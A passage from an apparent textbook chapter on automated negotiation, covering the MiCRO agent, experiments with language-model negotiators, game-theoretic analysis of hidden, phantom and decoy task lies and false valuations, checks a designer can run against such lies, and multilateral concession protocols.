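Despite these weaknesses, MiCRO has done well in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an annual contest between programs that know their own utilities but not their opponents'. *MiCRO Agent 2022* (de Jonge, 2022) reports that MiCRO outperformed the top agents of the 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019 contests in experiments. The original analysis used two-party negotiations in which utility is a weighted sum over issues. As an entrant in the contest, MiCRO came 9th out of 19 in 2022 and 2nd out of 15 in 2023.

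Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to three or more parties. In their version, an agent makes a new offer only if every other agent has kept pace. Matching the fastest or average conceder instead would let one stubborn agent profit while the others conceded to each other. The extension also counts accepting a new offer as a concession. Otherwise, an agent that kept accepting another's proposal would appear not to be conceding, and the remaining agents could wait forever.

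They tested it against the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 contests, which involved three-party negotiations. The ten scenarios came from the 2015 contest and included a dinner, a holiday and a car purchase. Every combination of three agents negotiated in every scenario, and the agents swapped preferences so that none had an easier role. The table gives utilities on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Agent | Mean utility | Mean utility when agreement was reached | Agreement rate |
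|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.40 | 87.53 | 92.62% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 (2018 winner) | 80.46 | 81.70 | 98.33% |
| PonPoko (2017 winner) | 79.59 | 88.07 | 89.64% |
| Atlas3 (2015 winner) | 75.84 | 76.51 | 99.00% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 is small, and Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues caution that it may not be statistically significant. The evidence that MiCRO is stable is stronger. If all three agents use it, each averages 83.69, and an agent that switched to one of the other strategies would get at most 75.91. Three agents using PonPoko are also in equilibrium, but they average 74.60 each, and one that switched to MiCRO would lose only 0.25.

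De Jonge observes that MiCRO is hard to exploit but cannot exploit weaker opponents. The multilateral results fit this description. Against two copies of AgreeableAgent2018, MiCRO averaged 86.05, while PonPoko got 91.81.

These results show that, in the contest's scenarios, an agent that knows only its own ranking can compete with programs that model their opponents. They do not show that disclosure would be worthless, because none of the agents received the others' true preferences. An agent can also have a high average score and still miss deals that would have been better for everyone. De Jonge concluded that the scenarios may be too simple to reward sophisticated modelling, and he presents MiCRO as a benchmark, not as a strategy for practical use. A negotiation over ten issues with five options each has nearly 10 million possible deals, so conceding one deal at a time could take far too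 long.

### Language models that know the other side's preferences

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested the value of disclosure in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and color. Each had private weights for these terms. In some conditions, one or both also received a summary of the other's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible, with advice to demand something in return for every concession. Each condition had 100 negotiations. A utility of 0 means the deal is no better for the agent than walking away, and 1 means it is the agent's ideal deal.

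| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The seller's loss is less than two standard errors and could be chance, but there is no sign of the expected gain. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better.

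By the middle of the negotiation, informed agents, especially buyers, had identified the other side's main priorities in their written reasoning with an accuracy of about 0.7. But sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior obtained almost the same price as those who didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

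In a second experiment, the agents had to write down what they would give and what they would ask for before each offer. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and brought the deals no closer to the Pareto frontier. Disclosure itself had cut the average distance to the frontier from 0.084 to 0.053, so it helped the two sides find better deals, even though the informed side did not reliably benefit.

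Sajja and colleagues compared newer models with a negotiator that follows the concession schedule described above. A customer and a caterer negotiated a contract for several weeks of deliveries, in six environments that differed in how unpredictable prices, spoilage and delivery losses were. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles in all nine pairings, three times in each environment. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement.

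About 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been without a contract, judged by what each side could expect if both kept to the terms. In four environments, all nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Only three pairings did so in one of the two most unpredictable environments, and only seven in the other.

The concession-based negotiator generally reached better contracts, and its advantage grew with uncertainty. It did so using crude estimates, with the customer assuming that every promised dish would arrive and the caterer calculating costs from average ingredient prices. The comparison somewhat favors it, because Sajja and colleagues plotted its best contracts from runs with many minimum targets, while each result for the language models is an average of three negotiations. The concession-based negotiator also played both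 sides, so the experiment does not show how it would perform against a language model.

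## Testing for lies about tasks and valuations

An agent can follow the concession rule in every round and still cheat, because the rule only compares its offers with one another. When agents negotiate based on declared tasks or utilities, a false declaration can change which deals belong to the negotiation set and which deal has the highest Nash product. An agent can also lie without declaring anything. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that it can behave as if false information were true, for example by applying the Zeuthen strategy to invented utilities.

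### Hidden, phantom and decoy letters

Postmen who announce their letters before negotiating can lie in three ways. They can hide a task by leaving a real letter off their list. They can announce a phantom task, which is a letter that does not exist and that they cannot produce. They can also announce a decoy task, which is a letter that does not exist but that they can produce on demand, for example by quickly writing one to the address they announced.

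Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) assume that a false list can be discovered only during the negotiation, not afterwards. They call a lie "safe" if nobody can discover it during the negotiation.

In one example of a hidden letter, eight stops, including the post office, are spaced 1 unit apart on a circular road. Agent 2 has a letter for the stop opposite the post office. Agent 1 has one for the stop next to the post office and one for a stop 3 units away in the other direction. Each agent would walk 8 units to deliver its own letters, but one agent could deliver all three in one 8-unit trip around the circle.

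Suppose the agents can propose only definite divisions of the letters. If both tell the truth, they toss a coin to decide who walks around the circle, and each saves 4 units on average. Now suppose agent 1 hides the letter for the stop next to the post office. Agent 1 would walk only 6 units to deliver its declared letter, so it can refuse any deal that makes it walk 8. In the only deal left in the negotiation set, agent 2 delivers both declared letters. Agent 2 walks 8 units and saves nothing, while agent 1 walks 2 units to deliver the hidden letter and saves 6.

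A phantom letter can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, both agents have letters for two addresses, one 2 units to the left of the post office and the other 1 unit to the right. Honest agents toss a coin for the nearer address and save 3 units each on average. Suppose agent 1 claims to have another letter for an address 3 units beyond the nearer one. Agent 2 would never agree to go there, because the round trip is 8 units and agent 2 would walk only 6 alone. Agent 1 therefore gets the right-hand side and agent 2 the left. Agent 1 walks to the nearer address and turns back, saving 4 units. The lie is safe because agent 2 cannot check whether agent 1 delivered anything to the farther address.

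Hiding the letter for the nearer address would have saved agent 1 the same 4 units. Only one deal would then appear to benefit both agents. Under that deal, agent 1 goes to the nearer address, where it can also deliver the hidden letter.

### What a lottery changes

These lies work because the agents can divide the letters in only a few ways, so a small change in the declared lists can leave only one acceptable deal. A definite division of the letters is called a pure deal. The agents can instead use mixed deals, which are the lotteries described earlier. All-or-nothing deals are one kind of mixed deal.

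Let c1 and c2 be the cost to each agent of doing its own declared tasks alone, and C the cost of one agent doing everything. When the postmen can use lotteries, the deals with the highest Nash product give each of them half the total saving:

(c1 + c2 − C) / 2

An all-or-nothing deal achieves this if agent 1 does everything with probability

p = 1/2 + (c1 − c2) / (2C)

On the circular road, hiding the letter lowers c1 from 8 to 6, so p falls from 1/2 to 3/8. With probability 3/8, agent 1 walks around the circle and delivers the hidden letter on the way. Otherwise it still has to make the 2-unit trip. Its average walk is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 units, so it saves 3.75, less than the 4 it would save by telling the truth.

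The phantom letter also leaves agent 1 worse off. It raises both c1 and C from 6 to 12, so agent 1 has to make every delivery with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. Even if agent 1 skips the invented address, it saves only 1.5 units on average instead of 3. With probability 1/4, agent 2 has to make every delivery and will ask for a letter that does not exist.

Because of this risk of exposure, a penalty can deter phantom letters, but not hidden letters, because they never have to change hands, or decoys, because the agent can produce them when asked.

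An agent can gain from decoys even when deals are all-or-nothing. In an example from 1996, seven stops lie 1 unit apart on a circular road: the post office and stops 1 to 6, in order. A 2-unit shortcut connects the post office to stop 3, with one more stop in the middle. Agent 2 has letters for stops 1 and 2, a trip of 4 units. Agent 1 has letters for stops 3 to 6, a trip of 6 units using the shortcut. Delivering everything takes 7 units, so if both agents are honest, each saves (6 + 4 − 7)/2 = 1.5 units.

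Now agent 1 claims to have a letter for the middle stop. It passes that stop anyway, so c1 is still 6, but delivering everything now appears to take 9 units because of the detour. The probability that agent 1 does everything falls from 9/14 to 11/18. When agent 1 does everything, it skips the middle stop and walks only 7 units, so it saves 6 − 11/18 × 7 = 1.72 units on average. Agent 2 saves 0.5.

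If c1 is greater than c2, anything that raises C and leaves c1 unchanged moves p down toward 1/2. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that if an agent knows only that its own tasks cost more than the other agent's, adding decoys along its own route may help it and will never harm it.

Agent 2 has to deliver everything with probability 7/18, and it would then expose the lie if agent 1 could not produce the letter for the middle stop. The lie gains agent 1 about 0.22 units, so any penalty above 0.57 units would make it unprofitable. In 1989 Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed an infinite penalty, which deters lying however small the chance of discovery, but a designer who can estimate the gain and the chance of discovery can set a much smaller penalty.

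### Cost functions and the 1996 classification

The decoy works because a letter that adds nothing to agent 1's own trip adds 2 units to the combined trip. The cost function c, which gives the cost of any set of tasks, determines whether this can happen. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three classes of cost function.

A cost function is subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately:

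c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y)

The postmen's costs are subadditive because they return to the post office. If they could stop at their last address, two addresses 1 unit from the post office in opposite directions would cost 1 unit each separately but 3 units together.

A cost function is concave if adding tasks to a longer list never costs more than adding them to a shorter list contained in it. If Y contains X, then

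c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X)

The postmen's costs are concave on any map without loops. In the phantom example, the farthest address costs 8 units on its own, but adds only 6 to a trip that already includes the nearer address on the same side. Costs on the circular road with the shortcut are not concave, because the middle stop adds nothing to the cost of agent 1's list but adds 2 units to the cost of the combined list.

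A cost function is modular if the only saving from combining two sets comes from the tasks they share:

c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y)

In this example, agents send faxes and pay once for each connection. If Paris costs 3, London 2 and Rome 4, an agent with faxes for Paris and London pays 5, and one with faxes for London and Rome pays 6. Sending all the faxes together costs 5 + 6 − 2 = 9, because the London connection is paid for only once.

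Every modular cost function is concave, and every concave one is subadditive. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1996 classification covers two agents that agree on a deal with the highest Nash product. "Can pay" means that the lie benefits the agent who tells it in at least one case.

| Cost function | Type of deal | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
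| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | Never pays | A penalty deters it | Can pay |
| Subadditive | Mixed | Can pay | A penalty deters it | Can pay |
| Concave | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Concave | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Pure | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
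| Modular | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |

In 1989 Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjectured that no safe lie benefits the liar with any type of mixed deal. *The case of the lying postman* later showed that hiding letters can. In the 1996 example, six addresses each lie 1 unit from the post office on separate roads. Each agent has letters for five of them, and they share four. Honest agents save 4 units each. If agent 1 hides its letter for one of the shared addresses, one of the deals with the highest product sends it to that address and one other with probability 3/4, and to the remaining four otherwise. Agent 1 can usually deliver the hidden letter without extra travel, and saves 4.5 units on average.

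This gain depends on which of several equally good deals the agents choose. If v is the probability that the deal sends agent 1 to the hidden letter's address, agent 1 saves 3 + 2v, so it gains from lying only if v is above 1/2. In the all-or-nothing deal, v is 5/12 and agent 1 saves 3.83. But in a monotonic concession protocol, agent 1 chooses its own offers, so it can propose deals in which it gains from the lie, and agent 2 has no reason to object.

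### Why concave costs discourage lies, and an exception

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1993), in *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation*, had already announced that an agent cannot gain by lying if costs are concave and the agents use all-or-nothing deals. To see why for invented tasks, suppose phantoms or decoys raise agent 1's declared cost by 4. Because costs are concave, they raise C by at most 4. The declared total saving, c1 + c2 − C, therefore does not fall, and neither does agent 2's half of it. But invented tasks create no real savings, so the agents together cannot save more than they would have with honest declarations. Since agent 2 gets at least as much as before, agent 1 cannot get more.

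The argument does not cover hidden tasks, for which the result does not always hold. Suppose five addresses are each 1 unit from the post office, on separate roads. Agent 1 has letters for all five, and agent 2 has letters for two of them. Costs are modular, so according to the table, no lie should benefit the agent who tells it when deals are all-or-nothing.

| | Agent 1 tells the truth | Agent 1 hides a letter for a shared address |
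|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's declared cost alone | 10 | 8 |
| Agent 2's cost alone | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of delivering everything | 10 | 10 |
| Probability that agent 1 delivers everything | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Agent 1's average walk | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 |
| Agent 1's real saving | 2 | 2.4 |

On a map like this, hiding a shared letter that takes 2 units of walking to deliver reduces agent 1's expected share of the main trip by 1 unit. But whenever agent 2 makes the main trip, agent 1 has to walk 2 units to deliver the hidden letter. The lie benefits agent 1 if it still makes the main trip more than half the time, which happens if even its shortened list requires more walking than agent 2's.

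This problem does not appear in the hidden-letter examples from 1989 and 1996, because both agents would have the same cost working alone. The 1996 proof fails at its last step, which is valid only if the lying agent's cost is no higher than the other's. The three "never pays" entries for hidden tasks with all-or-nothing deals therefore need that condition too.

### False valuations

Lies about utilities are harder to detect because no letters are missing or invented. Suppose agent 1 in the five-deal table reports utilities of 10, 9, 5, 3 and 1 instead of 10, 9, 7, 5 and 2.

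| Deal | Agent 1's true utility | Agent 1's reported utility | Agent 2's utility | True product | Reported product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| d2 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| d3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 42 | 30 |
| d4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 40 | 24 |
| d5 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

Under the Zeuthen strategy, the negotiation begins as it did with honest reports. Agent 1 offers d1, and agent 2 moves from d5 to d4. Agent 1 previously had to answer with d3, but now d2 is enough. Agent 1's reported willingness to risk conflict is then (9 − 3)/9 = 0.67, against (8 − 4)/8 = 0.50 for agent 2, so agent 2 has to concede again. If agent 2 offered d3, its willingness would be 0.33 against 0.44 for agent 1, so it would still have to concede. It therefore goes straight to d2. Agent 1 gets 9 instead of 7, and agent 2 gets 4 instead of 6.

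Checking the offers would not expose the lie, because Agent 1's reports preserve its true ranking and its only move, from d1 to d2, is a concession under both tests.

Agent 1 would gain even more from a bigger lie. If it reported 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the products would be 20, 16, 18, 16 and 9, and the agents would agree on d1. But if agent 2 also lies, reporting 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 10 for d1 to d5, the products are 10, 6, 6, 6 and 10, and a coin toss between d1 and d5 gives the agents average true utilities of 6 and 5.5. Both would have done better with d3, which gives them 7 and 6. Yet neither has a reason to report truthfully while the other lies. If agent 1 went back to its true utilities, the result would be d5, worth only 2 to it. If it instead lowered its reported value for d5 from 1 to 0.5, it would get d1.

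### Distorted preferences under Nash bargaining

Economists have studied cases in which agents may declare only concave utility functions, which limits this kind of escalation. A utility function is concave if each additional unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − t. The Nash product is highest at a tariff of 1/2 if the candidate's utility is t, and at 1/3 if the candidate's utility is √t. The square root describes a more cautious candidate, which gets much of its satisfaction from a low tariff and so has less reason to risk conflict for a higher one. That candidate would do better to report its utility as t, because it would then get a tariff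 of 1/2, worth 0.71 to it, instead of 1/3, worth 0.58.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analyzed this incentive. According to Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, an agent whose ranking of the outcomes is publicly known does best under Nash's rule to declare the least concave utility function consistent with that ranking, whatever the other agent declares. Two agents dividing a single good therefore both claim that their utility rises in proportion to their share, and each gets half. The lies help the more cautious agent and hurt the other, but none of the good is wasted. The conclusion may not hold if the agents can agree on lotteries, because an agent's attitude to risk then affects which agreements it finds worthwhile.

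With several goods, agents can also lie about which goods they prefer. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that, under Nash's rule and several others, they can still reach a reasonable outcome in equilibrium. It is the outcome they would reach if each started with half of every good and they traded at market prices.

In the earlier example, agent 1 gives goods A and B weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and agent 2 gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If both goods have the same price, agent 1 trades its half of B for agent 2's half of A, which raises their utilities from 0.5 each to 0.7 and 0.6. The agents can reach the same division by both falsely declaring that they value A and B equally. Every division that gives each of them half the declared value then has the highest product, and the tie-breaking rule in Sobel's game lets them select this one. Neither gains by changing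 its declaration, because the other's declaration limits it to what it could have bought at equal prices.

This is less reassuring than the result for a single good. Kıbrıs notes that when agents can misstate their preferences between goods, neither agent has a declaration that is best regardless of what the other does, and that manipulation can lead to outcomes that are not Pareto optimal. Sobel's result shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the agents will reach it.

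### Lies about what a goal is worth

The postmen cannot interfere with each other, so an agent gets help only if it declares a letter and hands it over. In other settings, one agent's actions may block another's goal or achieve it by accident. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a wife who wants to take the car to a baseball game and a husband who wants it out of the garage so he can do carpentry. If she takes the car, he gets what he wants without asking. He therefore has a reason to hide his goal, since declaring it would let her ask for something in return.

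Agents can also misstate how much a goal is worth to them. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's analysis, an agent's utility is based on the worth it declares, so declaring a lower worth makes it appear to gain less from a deal. Suppose each agent's goal is truly worth 10 and would cost 6 to reach alone, while a joint plan achieves both goals for a total of 8. If the agents can divide this cost freely, the highest Nash product gives them equal declared gains, and agent 1 pays

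(8 + agent 1's declared worth − agent 2's declared worth) / 2

If both agents are honest, each bears 4 of the plan's total cost of 8. If only agent 1 lies, declaring a worth of 6, its share falls to 2 and agent 2's rises to 6. If both declare 6, each bears 4 again. If both declare 3, their declared worths total 6, which is less than the plan's cost, so the negotiation fails even though the goals are truly worth 20 in total.

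The risk of conflict discourages agents from declaring less than 6, the cost of reaching the goal alone. This helps explain why Zlotkin and Rosenschein found the strict mechanism more stable than the tolerant one.

### Checks a designer can run

A designer can start by computing which class the cost function belongs to. Costs are concave if, for every two tasks i and j and every set S of other tasks,

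c(S with i) + c(S with j) ≥ c(S with i and j) + c(S)

For ten tasks, this takes 11,520 comparisons. Computing the costs is safer than relying on a description of the setting. For example, Zlotkin and Rosenschein classify a map as modular if every two stops are the same distance apart. But if that distance is 1 unit, the round trip to deliver to one address is 2 units and the round trip for two addresses is 3, while modular costs would require 4.

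The designer can also search for profitable lies directly. With five addresses, each agent has 32 possible lists of letters, including the empty list. For every pair of true lists, a program can try all 32 lists that agent 1 might declare, or 32,768 cases in all. In each case it should calculate agent 1's real cost, counting trips to deliver hidden letters but not trips for invented ones. This search would find the exception to the 1996 classification described above. It should cover every deal that ties for the highest product, since a lie may be profitable under only some of them.

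The designer may also need to change the disclosure rules. Requiring agents to hand over every declared letter before the lottery would expose phantom letters even when the agent that invented them ends up delivering everything. To catch hidden letters, the designer would have to drop the 1989 assumption that lies cannot be discovered later, and compare the letters each agent delivers with the declared lists. The penalty should exceed the largest gain from lying divided by the probability of detection. If an agent can gain 0.4 units and an audit catches one lie in ten, the penalty must be more than 4 units.

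To test for lies about valuations, the designer can vary one agent's reported utilities without changing how it ranks the deals, and measure how much the agent can gain. An impossibility theorem for bilateral trade shows that no mechanism can remove every incentive to lie about private valuations without giving up something else. Some rules still leave less room for lying than others.

One option is to replace utilities with ranks. In the five-deal table, agent 1's ranks would be 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and agent 2's would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The products are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, so d3 still wins, and neither agent can exaggerate how much it prefers one deal to another. False rankings are also easy to spot, because two agents' rankings of the deals in a negotiation set must be exact opposites. However, the deal with the highest product of ranks may not have the highest product of true utilities.

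Agent 1 could still claim that d4 and d5 are worse for it than conflict. Only three deals would then remain, with rank products of 3, 4 and 3, and d2 would win. To test that claim, the designer needs evidence of what agent 1 would get without an agreement, such as a written offer from another supplier.

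## More than two parties

With three or more agents, a new offer can be better for one recipient and worse for another, so the other-side test no longer determines what counts as a concession. The designer has to choose among several definitions. The comparison below again assumes that everyone's preferences are known and honestly reported.

Splitting the negotiation into two-party talks would avoid the problem, but it can rule out the best deals. Endriss describes three agents sitting in a circle, each holding one item. Each likes its left-hand neighbor's item best, its own second best and its right-hand neighbor's least. If two of them swap, one gets its favorite item and the other its least favorite, so no swap suits both. If all three pass their items to the right, each gets its favorite.

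### Agreement and seven kinds of concession

Endriss keeps the rounds and the conflict rule of the two-agent protocol but redefines agreement and concession. The agents agree on agent i's offer xi if every other agent j finds it at least as good as its own offer xj, that is, if uj(xi) ≥ uj(xj).

Either of two agents can prevent conflict by adopting the other's offer, but in a larger group, any remaining agent may still reject that offer and block the deal. Some groups can go ahead without everyone, as when most members can make a meeting time that others cannot. For such cases, *MOPaC* (Murukannaiah and Jonker, 2022) proposes a protocol that lets a subset of the parties agree.

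Endriss offers seven definitions of a concession, each comparing an agent's new offer with its last one:

- **Strong:** the new offer is better for every other agent.
- **Weak:** it is better for at least one other agent.
- **Pareto:** it is better for at least one other agent and worse for none of them.
- **Utilitarian:** it raises the sum of the other agents' utilities.
- **Egalitarian:** it raises the lowest utility among the other agents.
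- **Nash:** it raises the product of the other agents' utilities.
- **Egocentric:** it is worse for the agent making it.

With two agents, the first six criteria all reduce to the other-side test, and the egocentric criterion is the own-side test. With three agents, the first six differ from one another. Suppose agent 1's last offer was worth 8 to agent 1, 7 to agent 2 and 2 to agent 3.

| Agent 1's next offer | Strong | Weak | Pareto | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Egocentric |
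|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8, 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (6, 7, 3) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (6, 5, 3) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (6, 10, 1) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| (6, 6, 1) | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| (9, 8, 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The offers (6, 5, 3) and (6, 10, 1) each help one recipient at the other's expense. Whether they count as concessions depends on how the designer weighs one agent's gain against another's loss. This question of fairness does not arise in two-party negotiation.

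The utilitarian and egalitarian criteria also need a common unit of utility. For example, multiplying all of agent 3's utilities by 5 means that the move to (6, 10, 1) lowers the others' total from 17 to 15 instead of raising it from 9 to 11. The Nash criterion avoids this problem, as the Nash product does with two agents. The strong, weak, Pareto and egocentric criteria need only rankings.

### Termination, deadlock and checking

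Endriss examines whether each criterion guarantees that the negotiation ends, whether some agent can always concede before agreement, and whether the other agents can detect a false concession. The table gives the results, and one corrected proof is explained below.

| Criterion | Always terminates | Free of deadlock | Other agents can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak | No | Yes | If they announce their gains |
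| Pareto | Yes | No | If they announce their gains |
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | Yes | No | No |
| Nash | Yes | Only if every deal except conflict is worth more than 0 to everyone | No |
| Egocentric | Yes | Yes | No |

The two-agent termination proof also works for every criterion except the weak one. For example, each utilitarian concession raises the sum of the other agents' utilities, and an agent can do this only a finite number of times.

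Weak concessions can go on forever. Suppose agents 2 and 3 each insist on a deal worth 8 to itself. Agent 1 offers (6, 5, 2), then (6, 2, 5), then (6, 5, 2) again. Each switch counts as a weak concession because it benefits one of the other agents, but agent 1 has given up nothing and neither of the others is any closer to accepting. A limit on the number of rounds or a ban on returning to an earlier offer would stop this.

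Deadlock is harder to fix than endless negotiation. Endriss argues that a designer can fix endless negotiation by making the concession criterion stricter, but can fix deadlock only by relaxing it.

Negotiations with utilitarian concessions never deadlock. Suppose agent 1's current offer has the highest total utility. If the agents have not agreed, some agent, say agent 2, prefers its own offer to agent 1's. Agent 1's offer is worse for agent 2 but has at least as high a total, so it gives everyone except agent 2 a higher combined utility than agent 2's offer does. Agent 2 can therefore adopt it as a legal concession. The same argument works for Nash concessions, with the product of utilities in place of the sum, but it fails if an agent's utility can be 0.

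The other criteria can fail in a dispute over a single parking space. Suppose the space is worth 6 to whichever of three agents gets it, and the other two get 1 each from settling the matter. Every agent opens by claiming the space. Agent 1 could offer it to agent 2, but this is not a strong concession because agent 3 would gain nothing. It is not an egalitarian concession either, because agent 3 would still get only 1. If the losers get 0 instead of 1, Nash concessions are also impossible, since the product of the other agents' utilities is 0 whoever gets the space.

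Giving the space to agent 2 is a Pareto concession, because agent 3 loses nothing. Endriss's 2006 paper used a different example to argue that Pareto concessions can deadlock, but the example was wrong because one of the agents could still concede. Endriss withdrew it in *Errata* and called the question open. The following utilities settle the question.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
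| Agent 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose agent 1 offers x1, agent 2 offers x2 and agent 3 offers x3. They have no agreement, because agent 2 rejects x1, agent 3 rejects x2 and agent 1 rejects x3. But x1 is agent 3's favorite deal, x2 is agent 1's and x3 is agent 2's, so any agent that changed its offer would make another agent worse off. No agent can therefore make a Pareto concession or a strong concession.

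The agents reached this position by opening with their second choices, which the protocol allows. If three agents each have a single favorite and open with it, the first round cannot deadlock. Suppose agents 1 and 2 want different deals. If agent 3 likes agent 2's offer at least as much as agent 1's, agent 1 can concede by adopting agent 2's offer; otherwise, agent 2 can adopt agent 1's. But this guarantee holds only for the first round. If the table also contained three deals worth 10 to one agent and 0 to the others, the agents could open with those, concede to x1, x2 and x3, and deadlock there.

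Wooldridge and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a multilateral protocol that, according to Endriss, requires every concession to be both Pareto and utilitarian. The utilitarian condition is redundant, because a Pareto concession always raises the sum. They added backtracking, which lets an agent propose a deal that is neither a concession nor a repetition. In the table, the concession rule forbids agent 1 to move directly from x1 to x3, but with this option it could first backtrack to x2, which leaves agent 3 two units worse off, and then concede from x2 to x3, which benefits both of the others. Agent 2 gets 3 from x3 and only 2 from its own offer, so all three agree on x3. Endriss doubts that a protocol with backtracking still counts as a monotonic concession protocol, and unless backtracking is limited, the termination proof no longer holds.

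### Who can check a concession to a group

With two agents, the recipient can check a concession against its own preferences. Endriss extends this test to groups by asking whether every false concession is detectable by at least one other agent. Only the strong criterion meets this test without further communication, because a false strong concession leaves at least one recipient no better off, and that recipient can tell.

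Under the weak criterion, an agent that gains nothing from a new proposal can't tell whether it is a concession, because another agent may have gained. The agents can check the concession only if those who gain say so. Checking a Pareto concession also requires each recipient to confirm that it has lost nothing. If the criterion uses the sum, minimum or product of the agents' utilities, no recipient can check the concession alone, because each knows only its own utility.

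As with two agents, a recipient can falsely deny that it gained from a concession. In a larger group, more agents can dispute a genuine strong concession in this way. A recipient of a weak concession can make it look like a refusal to concede by staying silent.

To make a strong concession, an agent has to know what all the others prefer, and such a concession may not exist. An egocentric concession requires no knowledge of the others' preferences and never deadlocks, but the others cannot verify that the proposer has conceded. They may even be worse off, as with the move from (8, 7, 2) to (6, 6, 1). For agents that keep their preferences private, the egocentric criterion is the only practical one of the seven, unless they negotiate over something where a concession is obvious, such as the amount each will contribute to a shared cost.

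### Extending the Zeuthen strategy

Endriss also considers three ways to decide which member of a group should concede. All of them require full knowledge of the agents' utilities.

One is to measure each agent's willingness to risk conflict against the offer it likes least:

Zi = (ui(xi) − lowest value of ui among the current offers) / ui(xi)

The agent with the lowest value concedes. Wooldridge and colleagues proposed this rule too, but it can single out an agent that has no useful concession to make. Suppose the only deals are these, and each agent offers the deal with its own number:

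| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Willingness to risk conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 3 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

The rule requires agent 1 to concede, although the others would each lose only 1 by accepting x1. Moving to x2 would help agent 2 and hurt agent 3, but leave both of their values at 0.5. Agent 1's value would fall to 0, so it would have to concede again. The rule also picks the wrong agent by the standard of the Nash product, which is 810 for x1 and 400 for each of the other proposals. Endriss suggests choosing the agent with the lowest value among those that can make an effective concession.

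Another extension uses that product directly. The agent whose offer has the lowest product of all the agents' utilities concedes by making a new offer with a higher product. In Endriss's counterexample, agents 1, 2 and 3 make offers with utilities (5, 3, 3), (4, 2, 10) and (4, 10, 2), whose products are 45, 80 and 80. The negotiation ends immediately with agent 1's offer, which has the lowest product, because agents 2 and 3 would each get 3 from it and only 2 from their own offers.

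Endriss notes that agents 2 and 3 behaved oddly by not opening with their favorite deals, and leaves open whether such a case could arise in an actual negotiation. Under the Nash criterion, it cannot arise if the agents open with their favorites, every deal except conflict is worth more than 0 to everyone, and a single deal, d, has the highest product of utilities. An agent that must concede can always move to d. Its current offer is at least as good for itself as d but has a lower product, so moving to d must raise the product of the others' utilities. If the agent chooses the offer it likes best among the legal ones that raise this product, it never offers anything worse for itself than d. An offer that everyone accepts must then be at least as good as d for everyone, and only d meets that condition.

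Endriss's third proposal multiplies the utilities of each pair of agents and adds up the products. For (5, 3, 3) this gives 15 + 15 + 9 = 39. The agent whose offer has the lowest total concedes. Endriss calls the rule promising but reaches no verdict. It doesn't avoid the previous counterexample, where the agents still settle on the offer that scores 39 although the other two score 68 each. It can also favor an offer that leaves one agent with nothing, since (6, 6, 0) scores 36 and (3, 3, 3) only 27.

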